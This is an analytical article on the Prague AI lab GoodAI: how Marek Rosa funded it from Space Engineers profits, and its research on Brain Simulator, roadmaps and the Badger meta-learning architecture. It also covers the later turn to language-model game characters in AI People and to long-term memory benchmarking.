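# Marek Rosa's GoodAI: the strategy, changes of course and criticism of a small self-funded AGI lab

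## What GoodAI is and how it has been paid for

GoodAI is a company in Prague that the video game developer Marek Rosa started in 2014 to build general artificial intelligence, AI that can learn almost any intellectual task a human can do. Nearly all the funding whose amount is known came from Rosa, out of the profits of his game studio, Keen Software House. For about eight years the company looked for an AI architecture of its own, through its Brain Simulator program, a set of research roadmaps and a design named Badger. From 2022 it built agents and a game on other companies' language models. Since 2025 it has been developing autonomous drones, and GoodAI (2026) presented the second prototype in June 2026.

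Rosa usually contrasts general AI with narrow AI, which works well only at the job its makers trained it for. In a 2016 interview, Radio Prague's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1*, he gave self-driving cars, face recognition and the chatbots of the time as examples of narrow AI. He said such systems can't carry their knowledge over to another field or learn one skill on top of another, while a general system could do both. A general system might also learn to learn more efficiently, and Rosa saw "practically no limits" to what it could then learn to solve.

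TNW's *Meet the man searching for an A.I. that will solve everything* (2015) named DeepMind among the other companies with the same goal. Google already owned DeepMind, whereas GoodAI's backing came from a game studio. DeepMind is now one of the frontier labs, the handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable AI models of their time.

### Games first, then AI

Rosa got his first computer at about fourteen and became interested in robotics, AI, virtual reality and game programming. He told TNW that he chose games first to make some money, because a market for games already existed and the market for AI "was not very mature twenty years ago". By his account, he always meant games to fund his work on AI. He said this after the plan had worked, so hindsight may have made it sound neater than it was.

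He started Keen Software House in 2010. He received outside money at least once before his big success, Space Engineers. Rosa (2012), in *Interview with me*, shared an interview whose Czech title translates as "How I got an investment of a million euros", presumably for his games business. In Space Engineers, players design and build spaceships and stations. Keen put it on sale in October 2013 in early access, meaning that customers buy an unfinished game while the studio goes on developing it. The game is still active, and Rosa (2026), in *Marek's Dev Diary*, invited players to its thirteenth anniversary on 23 October 2026.

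By September 2015, Space Engineers and a sister game, Medieval Engineers, had together sold about 1.7 million copies. Rosa said in December 2019 that Space Engineers alone had sold 4 million, and he raised the figure to 5 million around the game's tenth anniversary in October 2023.

The AI work began as a research project inside Keen in January 2014, about three months after the game went on sale. Rosa (2015), in *Announcing GoodAI*, made it public on 7 July 2015 as a sister company, with himself as chief executive of both. He soon defined its mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible – to help humanity and understand the universe". He wanted to move fast because he believed an AI as adaptable as a person could improve itself and would then be "the last thing humans ever have to invent", since it could make later inventions on its own.

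### Following the money

In the 2015 announcement, Rosa wrote that he had invested $10 million about a year and a half earlier. The trade press reported the figure, including MCV in *Keen Software CEO invests $10m in new AI firm*, and it has appeared in nearly every description of GoodAI since. The date is a little surprising, because it means that either Space Engineers earned a great deal in its first three months, or Rosa committed the sum in January 2014 and paid it in as the profits arrived. His wording suggests a single investment but doesn't rule out payment in stages.

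A year after the announcement, *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) described the company as "still self-funded". Rosa wrote that he had kept adding money to the original $10 million and was prepared to add more so that GoodAI would always have at least $10 million in reserve. That is a strong promise for a lab with no product, because it commits him to replacing whatever the researchers spend from that reserve.

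The next change came with the Badger design in December 2019. Rosa (2019), in *GoodAI*, wrote that he was doubling the annual funding he provided, but didn't say how much it had been. He saw the number of hypotheses his team had to develop and test as the bottleneck, so he planned to hire ten researchers in 2020.

The fullest statement on funding is from April 2023, in GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), translated from Slovak. Rosa said that the company had used up the ten million and that he had put in another two to four million, though he didn't have "a precise count". Development was costing about two million dollars a year.

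The $12–14 million covers about nine and a quarter years, from January 2014 to April 2023, and averages $1.3–1.5 million a year. Rosa gave the current cost as $2 million a year, which is above that average, as expected if he did raise his funding in 2019.

One can also solve for the two rates. Say that Rosa paid *x* a year until December 2019 and 2*x* a year from then on. Six years at *x* plus three and a third years at 2*x* makes about 12.7*x*. If that equals $12–14 million, then *x* is somewhere between $0.95 million and $1.1 million, and the doubled rate is between $1.9 million and $2.2 million. This lands almost exactly on the $2 million from the interview, so the doubling probably happened. (The calculation assumes level funding within each period, which can't be quite right for a team that started with two developers.)

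The promised reserve fares worse. If $10 million had still been sitting untouched in 2023, Rosa's total would leave only two to four million for nine years of research, and in any case he said outright that the ten million was gone. One could save the promise by supposing that he meant money he held ready elsewhere, in Keen or in his own accounts. I find no support for that in his wording, which has the reserve belonging to "we", 

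and an owner with ten million set aside for his lab would have had less reason to go looking for investors, as Rosa was doing that same month.

Rosa (2024), in *My review of 2023 & Plans and predictions for 2024*, later wrote that he had invested "over $12M", which doesn't narrow the estimate much. Nine more months at the 2023 rate would have cost about $1.5 million, so either the April 2023 figure was near the bottom of his range, other income covered part of the cost, or the later total was somewhat more than $12 million.

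All of these figures come from Rosa himself, and none comes from audited accounts. *Keen Software House S.R.O. (Czech Republic)* (2026), a report sold by the business data vendor EMIS, covers a Czech company with the studio's name. Its free summary lists 25–49 employees and says that sales rose by 30 percent in 2024 while net profit fell by 18 percent. But EMIS classes the firm under real estate and dates its incorporation to July 2016, almost three years after Space Engineers went on sale, so it may well not be the company that collects the income from the game. Full accounts for GoodAI and the studio would show whether Rosa's money went in as capital or as loans, how much GoodAI earned by itself, and how the two companies split shared costs, such as those of the seventeenth-century orangery in Prague where both are based.

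### How self-funded was it?

Rosa described GoodAI as "still self-funded" in the 2016 post that introduced GoodAI Consulting, an arm that sold AI work to other companies. He said the arm grew out of high demand for his researchers' know-how. Clients would get preferential access to the core team and its results, while that team continued to work only on general AI. Rosa gave no revenue figure.

GoodAI also received European Union grants. Its *About* page lists iv4XR and VeriDream among the "EU and internal grant projects" that the company finished in October 2022, again without giving amounts. So GoodAI had some income that wasn't Rosa's, and its total spending up to 2023 may have been higher than the $12–14 million he put in. It can still be called largely self-funded, unless the grants and consulting brought in large sums.

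Rosa's search for investors in 2023 was a bigger change. Two years earlier he had told the same interviewer that he wasn't looking for any. Now he was in San Francisco to gauge the market, and he wanted $10–20 million, more than he could afford himself. That was about as much as he had put in since 2014, and it would have paid for five to ten years of work at GoodAI's rate of spending at the time. He explained that GoodAI had previously done fundamental research, but OpenAI's GPT models now let it build things to sell. He also hoped that the company's own game would bring in revenue.

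It is unclear whether anyone invested. In his review of 2023, Rosa names no investor and still describes the money as his own. *My review of 2024 plans and predictions* (Rosa, 2025) doesn't mention an investor either, though its long list of that year's achievements would probably have included a funding round of this size. Most likely, the search failed or Rosa dropped it. Outside investment may come up again with the drones, since Rosa (2025) announced in *Prometheus* that he was spinning the project out as GoodAI Swarm Robotics, to become "a real product and company". An outsider could invest in that company without investing in the whole lab.

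### About thirty people

GoodAI grew quickly to about 30 people and then stopped growing. It began with two developers and was approaching 30 staff by September 2015. Rosa counted 30 researchers in August 2016, although the company's history page lists 20 researchers, scientists and programmers for that month; his number may include people in other roles. In December 2019 he reported over 30, including consultants. An undated company profile on the job site Welcome to the Jungle, online in April 2025, also gives "around 30". Rosa's January 2024 figure of over 100 covers both companies.

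If the team stayed at about 30, it didn't double with the funding, whether or not GoodAI made the ten hires it planned for 2020. Two million dollars a year for 30 people is roughly $67,000 each, which has to cover salaries, offices and the computing power to train and run AI models.

### What an owner's money allows

Because Rosa used his own money, he could pay for work that had no customers and that few investors would back. TNW noted in 2015 that GoodAI looked far from earning anything, and that one of its job advertisements described a project of at least ten years. Rosa could also give results away. He released Brain Simulator free for non-commercial use, and published Badger with demonstration code while it was still at the toy-task stage. He didn't keep Badger secret because he thought that the sooner everyone got to general AI, the better for all.

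Rosa also had nobody to hold him to an earlier plan. In 2016 he wrote that GoodAI aimed for general AI, not narrow uses. In January 2024 he wrote that its primary objective had "always" been practical products. Both can be true if the products were to come at the end, but an outside investor would probably have asked him which was the goal.

In exchange for this freedom, the lab depends on one studio, which depends largely on one game. Rosa said in 2023 that Keen's sales go up or down by 30 percent depending on how many updates it releases, and that Keen was then between updates because the one in progress had turned out harder than expected. A 30 percent fall in sales could reduce the money available for GoodAI by much more than 30 percent, because the studio has to pay its programmers whether or not an update is ready. If its fixed costs were 70 percent of normal sales, for example, such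 a fall would wipe out the whole profit, which pays for the lab.

Rosa also said that Space Engineers had sold consistently for ten years, but his round figures suggest that sales slowed, from 4 million copies in the first six years to about one million in the next four. Copies sold don't directly measure income, and Keen also sells paid add-ons, one of which was part of the game's most successful update, in 2024.

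Keen also needs money for its own work. By January 2024, the team building its new game engine, VRAGE3, had more than 30 programmers, about as many people as all of GoodAI. Keen released a sequel to Space Engineers in early access in January 2025. It also still adds free content to the original game, with three major updates in 2026 according to Rosa's *Marek's Dev Diary* of November that year.

Some players resented the arrangement from the start. An anonymous commenter on the 2015 announcement, who had bought Space Engineers in early access, predicted that Keen would abandon it unfinished now that it had earned enough to pay for AI research. Keen has not abandoned the game, which was still receiving updates in 2026. But when Rosa presented Badger in 2019, the first commenter on the post asked him to get back to work on Medieval Engineers.

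## The search for its own general architecture, 2014 to 2021

### Going straight for general AI

Rosa first planned to build general AI directly rather than develop narrow products to sell, even if the lab had little to show for many years. He expected human-level AI to take ten years or more when he first presented the project in April 2015, in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment* (Rosa, 2015). He later gave Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation a looser estimate of thirty years, or perhaps sooner, in *5 Q's for Marek Rosa, Founder of GoodAI*.

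His most interesting argument was the inventor's paradox, an idea from the mathematician George Pólya. In August 2016 Rosa quoted the programmer Bruce Tate's version of it, that a general solution is often easier to find than a specific one because its algorithm may be simpler. For example, adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 500,500 almost at once and works for every other *n* too. If intelligence is like that, a company that builds a face recogniser, then a driving system, then a chatbot is doing more work than it would need to build one general system.

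Rosa also told New that optimising separate abilities could slow GoodAI down, and that a need to commercialise quickly would pull the team away from its goal. Given how much he expected general AI to do, even a small chance of building it might be worth more than a good narrow product.

The paradox is weaker than it looks, though. The formula for sums is easy to use because someone has already found it, and because the general problem is easy to state. Nobody could state the problem of general intelligence that precisely in 2014, and Rosa later admitted that GoodAI began with "only a vague idea of what to do". It started with narrow systems. Rosa told TNW in 2015 that his team still had several, and that he hoped to replace them with more universal ones along the way.

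### Brain Simulator

GoodAI's researchers joined those pieces in Brain Simulator, a Windows program in which the user designed an "artificial brain" by drawing a diagram. *Platform for Rapid Prototyping of AI Architectures* (2015), by Hroššo, Knopp and colleagues, describes how it worked. Each box in the diagram, called a node, held an algorithm such as a neural network or an image filter. The user drew lines from one node's output to another's input, pressed run, and could then watch the data change and adjust the settings. This made teamwork easier. For example, the researchers built the parts of one game-playing system separately and joined them without trouble just before the deadline.

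That player learned Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It divided the screen image into objects and kept the last ten it had looked at in a working memory. It also added up the game states in which it received a reward and, separately, those in which it received a penalty, then scored each new state by how much it resembled the reward total rather than the penalty total. An action that raised this score counted as correct, and a network learned to choose such actions.

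The maze task required the agent to plan a series of steps to turn on a light. The light's switch was behind a locked door, and the switch for that door was behind another locked door. GoodAI used a form of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring by passing the value of a reward back through the steps that lead to it. This is very slow when the chain of steps is long, so the team rewarded the agent for any change it caused and gave it a separate learning module for each thing it could change. After the agent had explored for a while, the researchers could "order" it to turn on the light, and it would open the doors in the right sequence.

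In *General AI team at Keen Software House hits 2nd milestone* (Rosa, 2015), Rosa presented the maze as a sign that the team was on the right track. He also acknowledged a shortcut. The maze agent received its world as eight numbers, whereas the earlier game player had worked from raw pixels. The next step was to get an agent through the maze from visual input.

In a third demonstration, a six-legged robot in Space Engineers learned to walk towards a symbol by copying a hard-coded guide. Hroššo and colleagues imagined the three systems as parts of one mind, in which the robot's system would control movement, the Breakout player's would reach a goal and the maze agent's would order the goals. They left combining them to future work, a big omission because Rosa held that generality would come only from connecting abilities in the right architecture. They claimed no theoretical novelty for any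 of the three. Earlier that year, DeepMind had shown that a single network design could learn dozens of Atari games from the screen.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had looked at Brain Simulator, told MIT Technology Review in 2015 that it was a worthwhile contribution but might be very hard to use as the basis for a more general AI. One reason for such doubt is that the software let users connect modules quickly but didn't help them decide which modules to connect.

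Rosa's April 2015 milestones included an agent that would learn a variety of games without forgetting any. His August 2016 progress report doesn't mention such an agent. By then he described the Brain Simulator year as a time of exploring approaches, and he had settled on an agent that gradually accumulates skills. Brain Simulator suited that plan badly because the user had to fix the size of each memory block before a run, and an agent that keeps adding skills presumably needs a network that can grow.

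### A map of the whole problem

GoodAI spent much of the next year on planning. Rosa thought that AI researchers were neglecting the "big picture" and that even modest progress on it could therefore have a large effect on everyone's detailed work. *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review* (Rosa, 2016) announced the release of two documents that November, one on what intelligence is and one on the order of steps for building it.

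In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) treated intelligence as a search for solutions to problems. They defined a skill as any assumption that narrows the search or steers it somewhere more promising. Their example is a newborn who has to get to the airport. She will almost certainly never get there by trying things at random, but she has a chance if her parents first teach her to crawl, walk and open doors, which they can do without knowing about the airport.

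Teaching a task in stages can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a learner has to try. A task that takes 20 correct actions in a row, with four choices each time, has 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. If a teacher divides it into four lessons of five actions and confirms when the learner has completed each one, the learner has at most 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 sequences to try. But this reduction depends on the teacher knowing how to divide the task, and nobody knew how to do that for general intelligence.

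The roadmap was supposed to divide the work into separate research problems. It was a partly ordered list of skills, some for the designers to build in and some for the AI to learn, and each skill the AI couldn't yet acquire became a research problem. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI* (2016), Rosa and Feyereisl added the demanding condition that the solution to each problem should ideally build on the solutions to simpler ones. By this standard even chess remained unsolved, because chess programs don't build on earlier skills.

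Three projects grew up around the documents:

- School for AI was a set of virtual worlds with a curriculum of learning tasks, so that an agent wouldn't waste time rediscovering what its teachers already knew.
- Arnold Simulator was the successor to Brain Simulator. It was to run large networks whose connections could change, as many small units working in parallel and sending each other messages.
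- The AI Roadmap Institute was to compare different groups' plans for general AI in a common vocabulary and show where they agreed, where they parted and what was missing.

The framework's weakness is that it rules out little. Rosa and Feyereisl counted abilities, heuristics, behaviours, algorithms and biases as skills, and conceded that the definition was very broad. They called the document an early, informal version and planned to add mathematics and proofs later. This version could help a team choose its questions, but it made no prediction that an experiment could refute.

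School for AI's choice to put its agents in a visual world also looks worse in hindsight, because the systems that later came closest to generality started from text. A rival environment, CommAI-env, gave agents only messages from a teacher. Rosa and Feyereisl called the two complementary, but suspected, perhaps rightly, that the language-centred approach would make it harder to compare tasks and measure their difficulty.

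GoodAI eventually built one fairly complete architecture in this spirit, *ToyArchitecture* (Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, 2019), which was meant to fall between narrow AI and grand theories that no computer can run. It was a hierarchy of units called experts. Each expert learned to model a small part of the input and passed the next level a summary that people could inspect. The designers still fixed in advance which inputs each expert received and how many states it could represent.

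### Badger

Badger, published in December 2019, was an attempt to learn much of what designers had so far chosen by hand. According to Rosa, five years of trying different approaches had convinced his team that they wanted an agent that adapts quickly to new tasks. They then asked whether training could discover the building blocks of such an agent, which is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Rosa liked the answer enough to double his yearly funding of the lab. He named Badger after the honey badger, which he admired for solving problems far outside its usual surroundings.

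Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019), in *BADGER*, described an agent that consists of many small units, again called experts. All of them follow the same policy, meaning the same rule for what to do with the information they have. Each has its own memory. At every step an expert reads its inputs and the other experts' messages, updates its memory, and sends messages of its own. In simple notation, expert *i* computes

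(*hᵢ*′, *mᵢ*′, *yᵢ*′) = π(*hᵢ*, *xᵢ*, *Mᵢ*; θ)

Here *hᵢ* is the expert's memory, *xᵢ* is what it observes and *Mᵢ* is the set of messages it has received. The primed terms are its new memory, its outgoing message and its output. θ is the weights of the policy π and has no index *i* because every expert uses the same weights.

Learning happens at two speeds. In the inner loop, which is the agent's lifetime, θ stays fixed, so whatever the agent learns has to go into its memories and messages. The outer loop is the slower training that finds θ in the first place:

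best θ = arg min E[*L*(*T*, θ)]

*T* is a task drawn from the training set, and *L* measures how badly an agent with weights θ does on it over a whole lifetime, for example by its error at the last step. E is the average over tasks. The outer loop therefore favours policies that adapt well across tasks.

Take an agent with two experts that must guess two hidden numbers, 3 and 1. Each expert supplies one guess. The only feedback is the average squared error, and only expert 1 sees it. A policy that had learned to search could produce this:

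| Step | Guesses | Error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 5 | Expert 1 stores the error and tries a higher number |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2.5 | The error fell, so expert 1 goes higher |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 1 | It goes higher again |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.5 | And again |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 1 | The error rose, so expert 1 returns to 3 and sends expert 2 a message to start |
| 6 | 3, 1 | 0 | Both stay where they are |

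Expert 1's memory now contains the fact that the first number is 3. With new hidden numbers, the same θ would fill the memories differently. So θ contains a search method that stores its results in the memories.

Rosa and colleagues wanted all the experts to share one policy. They argued that a single expert is too small to store the solutions to every task, so training would have to put general rules of coordination into the policy and leave the details to memory. A shared policy would also make it possible to enlarge the agent by copying an expert, without retraining. On its *Badger architecture* page, GoodAI later described this modularity as a key advantage that should let the system scale further than one built as a single block.

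### What the experiments showed

The 2019 experiments used larger versions of this guessing game. In one, three experts had to find three numbers, and again only one expert saw the error. When the outer loop counted only the error at the end of the lifetime, the agent's guesses swung back and forth and hit the target at step 20. When the outer loop rewarded speed, under otherwise similar conditions, the agent headed for the target as fast as it could and stayed there. This is good evidence for the basic mechanism, because changing what counted as success led training to find a different way of searching.

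The other main experiment tested whether an agent could handle more numbers than it had trained on. The researchers trained it on three numbers for 150,000 batches of examples, then on six for 50,000, and then on a random count between three and six for 100,000, with 5 to 40 experts, and tested it on up to ten. The final agent's accuracy fell as the count rose, but at ten it still did better than chance and better than an agent that gives the same average answer for every number. An ordinary neural network with three fixed outputs couldn't attempt the ten-number version without changes.

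The task is very easy, however, for anyone who knows how the error is calculated. In the two-number example, the guesses (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give errors of 5, 2.5 and 4.5, and algebra then yields 3 and 1. The same method finds ten numbers with eleven test guesses. This isn't a fair comparison, because Badger had to discover its method from the feedback. But doing so took about 15 million training examples, if the batches stayed at their initial size of 50, and required a carefully staged start. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the agent got stuck giving one average answer for everything.

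Rosa and colleagues acknowledged that this was far from their goal. They wrote that their trained policies were "most likely coding very task-specific properties" and wouldn't carry over to other tasks. This is a serious admission, because a shared policy was supposed to force task-specific knowledge out of θ.

They also estimated that the outer loop could multiply the computation needed by 100 to 1,000. They replied that all meta-learning has this problem, and that using 1,000 times the computation once is worthwhile if everyone's later training then needs 5 percent less. On those figures, it would take 20,000 later training runs of the original size to break even. An industry could do that many runs, but only with a policy general enough for everyone to use, which GoodAI didn't have.

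### Objections to Badger

A reader of Rosa's blog, posting as Maciej M., had once designed expert systems and objected that GoodAI had reinvented the blackboard architecture. In a blackboard system, several specialist programs solve a problem together by reading from and writing to a shared store. He expected Badger to have the same limits as those older systems, which needed people to put the knowledge in and worked only on small, well-defined problems. Rosa replied that people design the coordination in a blackboard system by hand, whereas Badger's outer loop learns it. He asked for an example of an older system that learned its coordination.

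Rosa had the better of this exchange on novelty, and the reader then granted that the combination was "quite unique". The reader's stronger point was that the designers still choose what the system optimises. He argued that people can form most of their own goals and Badger couldn't. Rosa agreed that the outer loop needs a target, in this case the time it takes to adapt to new tasks, but he hoped the learned policy would come to create further goals of its own. The 2019 experiments show no sign of this, and they were small, well-defined problems, as the reader had said.

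GoodAI's own researchers found a more specific difficulty. In *Trainability of Badger*, Šimánek (2020) studied why a simplified version was so hard to train on the guessing game. Its error would stay flat for long stretches, drop, and go flat again, and training usually took many thousands of iterations. The main cause was symmetry. At the start all the experts are interchangeable, and improving one guess reduces the error as much as improving another. The training signal therefore favors no direction, and the system drifts until chance breaks the symmetry. Šimánek measured how much information pairs of experts shared, and found that training progressed only once the experts had become more different from each other.

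So the shared policy, Badger's central idea, was also a source of its trouble. Giving each expert's output a different weight breaks the tie and removes the first flat stretch, but the designer has then imposed the division of labour that the experts were supposed to learn.

Šimánek's results also cast some doubt on the hope of growing an agent by copying experts. In 2019 Rosa and colleagues had reported that, on a related task, performance kept improving as experts were added beyond the number used in training. Šimánek found that each new expert contributed less than the last, and that past some number, extra experts only slowed training. The set-ups differed, so both findings may be right, but together they don't support the idea that the design scales in general.

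The most damaging gap was the lack of any proof that Badger beat the alternatives. Without it, outsiders had little reason to prefer Badger, however sensible its principles sounded. The 2019 tests compared it with chance and with a single average answer, not with other meta-learning methods. Tests on standard benchmarks, such as recognising handwritten digits, were still planned.

### The 2021 roadmap

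GoodAI (2021) set out its plans for the next year in a new research roadmap, including work by outside researchers it funded. The roadmap replaced the earlier ordered list of human skills with four abilities an agent should have: learning to learn, learning throughout its life, inventing its own goals, and coping with problems unlike those in training.

Badger had by now split into six variants. Koopman Badger, a learned method for training other models, was perhaps the most promising. GoodAI reported that it performed significantly better on new tasks than earlier methods of its kind, but gave no figures. In another variant, experts on a grid learned a common language for translating between alphabets. Attention Badger, in which every expert can draw information from every other, accepted inputs of varying size but scaled badly, because the computation grows with the square of the number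 of experts.

Another variant, Beyond-Backprop Badger, aimed to learn a complete replacement for the usual way of training neural networks. A minimal working agent was still in development. Meanwhile, Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a similar system, in which many small networks share weights and learn by exchanging messages. GoodAI acknowledged that the system had a lot in common with Badger and studied it for ideas. The similarity was encouraging for the principle behind Badger, but it meant that GoodAI was no longer the only group working on it.

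Manual Badger, by contrast, dropped the outer loop. Researchers wrote the experts' initial rules themselves and watched what a large population of experts would do. This had been a side project in 2019, and it fits poorly with Rosa's answer to the blackboard critic that nobody designs Badger's coordination by hand. GoodAI reported in May 2021 that Keen's programmers had used Manual Badger to evaluate ways of making Space Engineers do more work in parallel.

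The central claim remained unproven. In 2019 Rosa and colleagues had listed the evidence they still needed, including an agent that learns new skills without losing old ones, reuses what it knows, and improves its own ability to learn. These were still goals in the 2021 roadmap. In a November 2022 interview with prg.ai, Rosa valued Badger mainly as a common language for discussing general AI and said it "hasn't reaped practical results yet". GoodAI had run only smaller, intermediate experiments with it. In 2022 the company also began to build on other companies' language models.

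## The turn to language models, games and drones since 2022

Rosa's second strategy was to build agents on language models that other companies had trained, and to sell the results. In an April 2023 Forbes interview, he said that his real goal had always been commercialisation, which GPT systems had now made possible. He wanted to make something useful that people would buy, not only write technical conference papers.

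There is a good case for the turn to language models, because Badger had needed a learned policy general enough to use on many tasks and GoodAI never found one. Language models already had a great deal of general knowledge, and GoodAI could pay to use one even though it could hardly have trained one on its budget. It could then work on what the models lacked, chiefly memory and a way to act. When a reader of Rosa's blog objected in 2023 that an AI raised like a newborn was bound to fail, someone at GoodAI, presumably Rosa, answered that the AI didn't have to learn that way, because language models "already know much more than any baby or even adult". Seven years earlier, Rosa and Feyereisl had used a newborn as their main example of how a learner builds up skills.

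A lab that sells a product also learns sooner whether it is on the wrong track. In *AI People*, Rosa (2024) explained why GoodAI was making its own game instead of AI tools for other studios. He wrote that technology developed apart from a finished product can go in misguided directions and go too long without feedback. He was writing about game tools, but this also describes GoodAI's first eight years rather well.

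Rosa chose games because an agent that works only most of the time can still be fun, whereas a self-driving car that works only most of the time is dangerous. But he admitted in the Forbes interview that the game "detracts a bit" from the goal of general AI, since his team had to make the characters more dramatic than real people to entertain players. He had once said that a need to commercialise quickly would pull the team off course, and to some extent it did.

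### When the turn happened

Rosa's accounts of when GoodAI turned to language models differ. In April 2024 he wrote that GoodAI had found its direction with language-model characters "about three years ago", which would be 2021. But in *Marek Rosa*, a prg.ai interview from November 2022, he said the game had "recently" switched to pre-trained language models.

Both dates can be right if GoodAI tried the models in 2021 and committed to using them in the game in 2022. Rosa listed GPT-3, GPT-J and GPT-Neo as the models behind the early prototypes, and all three were available by the middle of 2021. In October 2022, GoodAI posted a piece in which he discussed language models for game development. The company as a whole probably changed course later still. In the November interview, Rosa still described it as in its fundamental research stage. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days after the interview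 appeared, and by April 2023 Rosa was talking about commercialisation.

### How a language-model character works

Most games script their non-player characters, or NPCs, in advance. In GoodAI's game a language model decides what they do. Rosa's favourite example has a married couple and a player, who tells the wife that he saw her husband kissing another woman. With the steps that Rosa described in 2024, the scene would go roughly like this:

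1. The game writes a prompt that describes the room, the characters and their biographies, together with any memories that matter now, including the player's accusation.
2. The language model replies with the characters' next actions. The wife might walk over to her husband and confront him.
3. The game carries out these actions. If one of them is impossible, perhaps because the model has her pick up something that isn't there, the game returns an error and the model suggests a correction.
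4. The game stores what happened as new memories and uses them in later prompts.

In one run, the argument escalates until the wife hits her husband with a frying pan and he runs away. In another, he persuades her that the player made the story up, and she goes after the player instead. GoodAI wrote neither ending. Another component, the AI Director, steers the characters' behaviour towards a plot.

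The weak point is that the model's text can contradict the state of the game. Rosa acknowledged that a character might mention handing over an item when it hadn't. Step 3 catches failed actions, but it wouldn't catch a false statement in conversation, because that isn't an action. Speed and cost were also problems, because every exchange requires paid model output. GoodAI kept most scenes to about five characters.

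### AI People, from promise to closure

In April 2023, Rosa was asked whether the game would come out that year. He said "Certainly yes" and called it basically done. He announced it as AI People a year later, still without a release date, and an alpha version followed on 19 September 2024.

Rosa (2024), in *AI People Alpha Officially Released!*, called the game essentially a proof of concept. Sessions lasted ten minutes at most, and the scenarios had no end goals. Players had to join a waiting list and could get the game only through GoodAI's own platform. It cost $10 a month, which bought 1,000 credits to pay for the computing behind the characters' replies. Rosa knew gamers weren't used to paying this way, and he hoped a model running on the player's own computer would later allow a one-time purchase.

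That model came in December. In a second post titled *AI People*, Rosa (2024) said the whole game could now run offline, without credits, on a graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. This solved the cost problem for players who had such a card, but it also removed their main reason to buy more credits. GoodAI had not yet replaced the subscription with a one-time price.

The game closed seven months after the alpha. GoodAI announced in April 2025 that the game was entering a new phase of development and would be unavailable "for an indefinite period". The company had not announced a reopening in its posts up to August 2026.

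GoodAI doesn't seem to have published sales or subscriber numbers for *AI People*, and there is little sign of public interest in the game. When an employee named Aleš presented it on OpenAI's developer forum, the first person to reply asked whether it was real. A forum thread is weak evidence, but a popular game would probably have left more traces, and GoodAI would have had less reason to close it.

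Other studios did release games with chatbot characters. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* reported hundreds of thousands of players and divided reviews for a martial arts game that includes them. Whispers from the Star, a smaller game in which the player talks a stranded astronaut through her troubles, launched at $7.99 to "Very Positive" reviews, according to Notebookcheck's *Steam launch*. So Rosa was probably right that some players wanted characters they could talk to. Both games gave players something to talk about, either a large world to explore or a person to rescue, while the AI People alpha mostly asked players to invent that for themselves.

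### Giving language models a memory

A language model on its own retains nothing between calls. It can use only the text in its context window, and once a conversation outgrows the window, the earliest parts drop out. GoodAI's characters and agents needed to retain more than that.

In March 2024 the company released Charlie Mnemonic, a free, open-source assistant that combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with GoodAI's memory system. In *Introducing Charlie Mnemonic*, Alloin, Hovorka and colleagues (2024) contrasted it with ordinary retrieval, where a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In their system a new memory could also modify older ones, so a user could add items to a shopping list over several weeks, remove some, and then ask for the current list. The system never deleted anything, though, so if a user told Charlie to stop doing something, it would stop, but the original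 instruction stayed in the store.

To measure progress, GoodAI built the LTM (long-term memory) Benchmark, which Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024) presented in *Beyond Prompts* at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They argued that most tests give a model one long prompt and one question, whereas people talk to assistants for a long time and keep changing the subject. The benchmark therefore mixed all its tests into a single conversation. The tester might add toothpaste to a shopping list, tell a joke, change a favourite colour, and only much later ask what was on the list.

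There were eleven scenarios, each worth one point and repeated three times. In one, the agent had to add a quotation to its *n*th reply, counting from then, and many agents miscounted by one. In another, it played a restaurant customer and had to speak up when the waiter brought the wrong dish. The researchers varied the memory span, the stretch of conversation over which they scattered a test's messages, from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

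These are some of the scores. The maximum was 11, except at the shortest span, where it was 10.

| Agent | Context window (tokens) | 2,000 span | 120,000 span | 500,000 span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus + GoodAI memory | 16,384 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B + GoodAI memory | 8,000 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
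| GPT-4o-mini | 128,000 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini + GoodAI memory | 16,384 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini + MemGPT | 16,384–40,000 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini + MemoryBank | 16,384–60,000 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

GoodAI's memory system kept a searchable database of past messages and a short scratchpad that always stayed in the model's context. With the same language model, it beat two rival systems, MemGPT and MemoryBank, at every memory span. Llama 3 was nearly useless in a long conversation without the system but performed respectably with it. The mixing of tasks contributed to Llama 3's difficulty as well as the length, since it scored 8.2 when it was given the tests one at a time.

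But when the conversation fitted into a large context window, the memory system usually made a strong model worse. With it, Claude 3 Opus scored 1.7 points lower at 120,000 tokens and 1.5 points higher at 500,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the largest window and no added memory, beat every memory agent at 500,000. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues overstated their results when they said that short-context models with memory did as well as or better than models with larger contexts. Much of what GoodAI had built compensated for small windows, which the companies that trained the models could enlarge themselves.

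The scores are also rough. The researchers acknowledged that three repetitions are "not very reliable", and a person sometimes had to correct the automatic marking. More runs would have been expensive, as the paper's experiments had already cost about $7,200.

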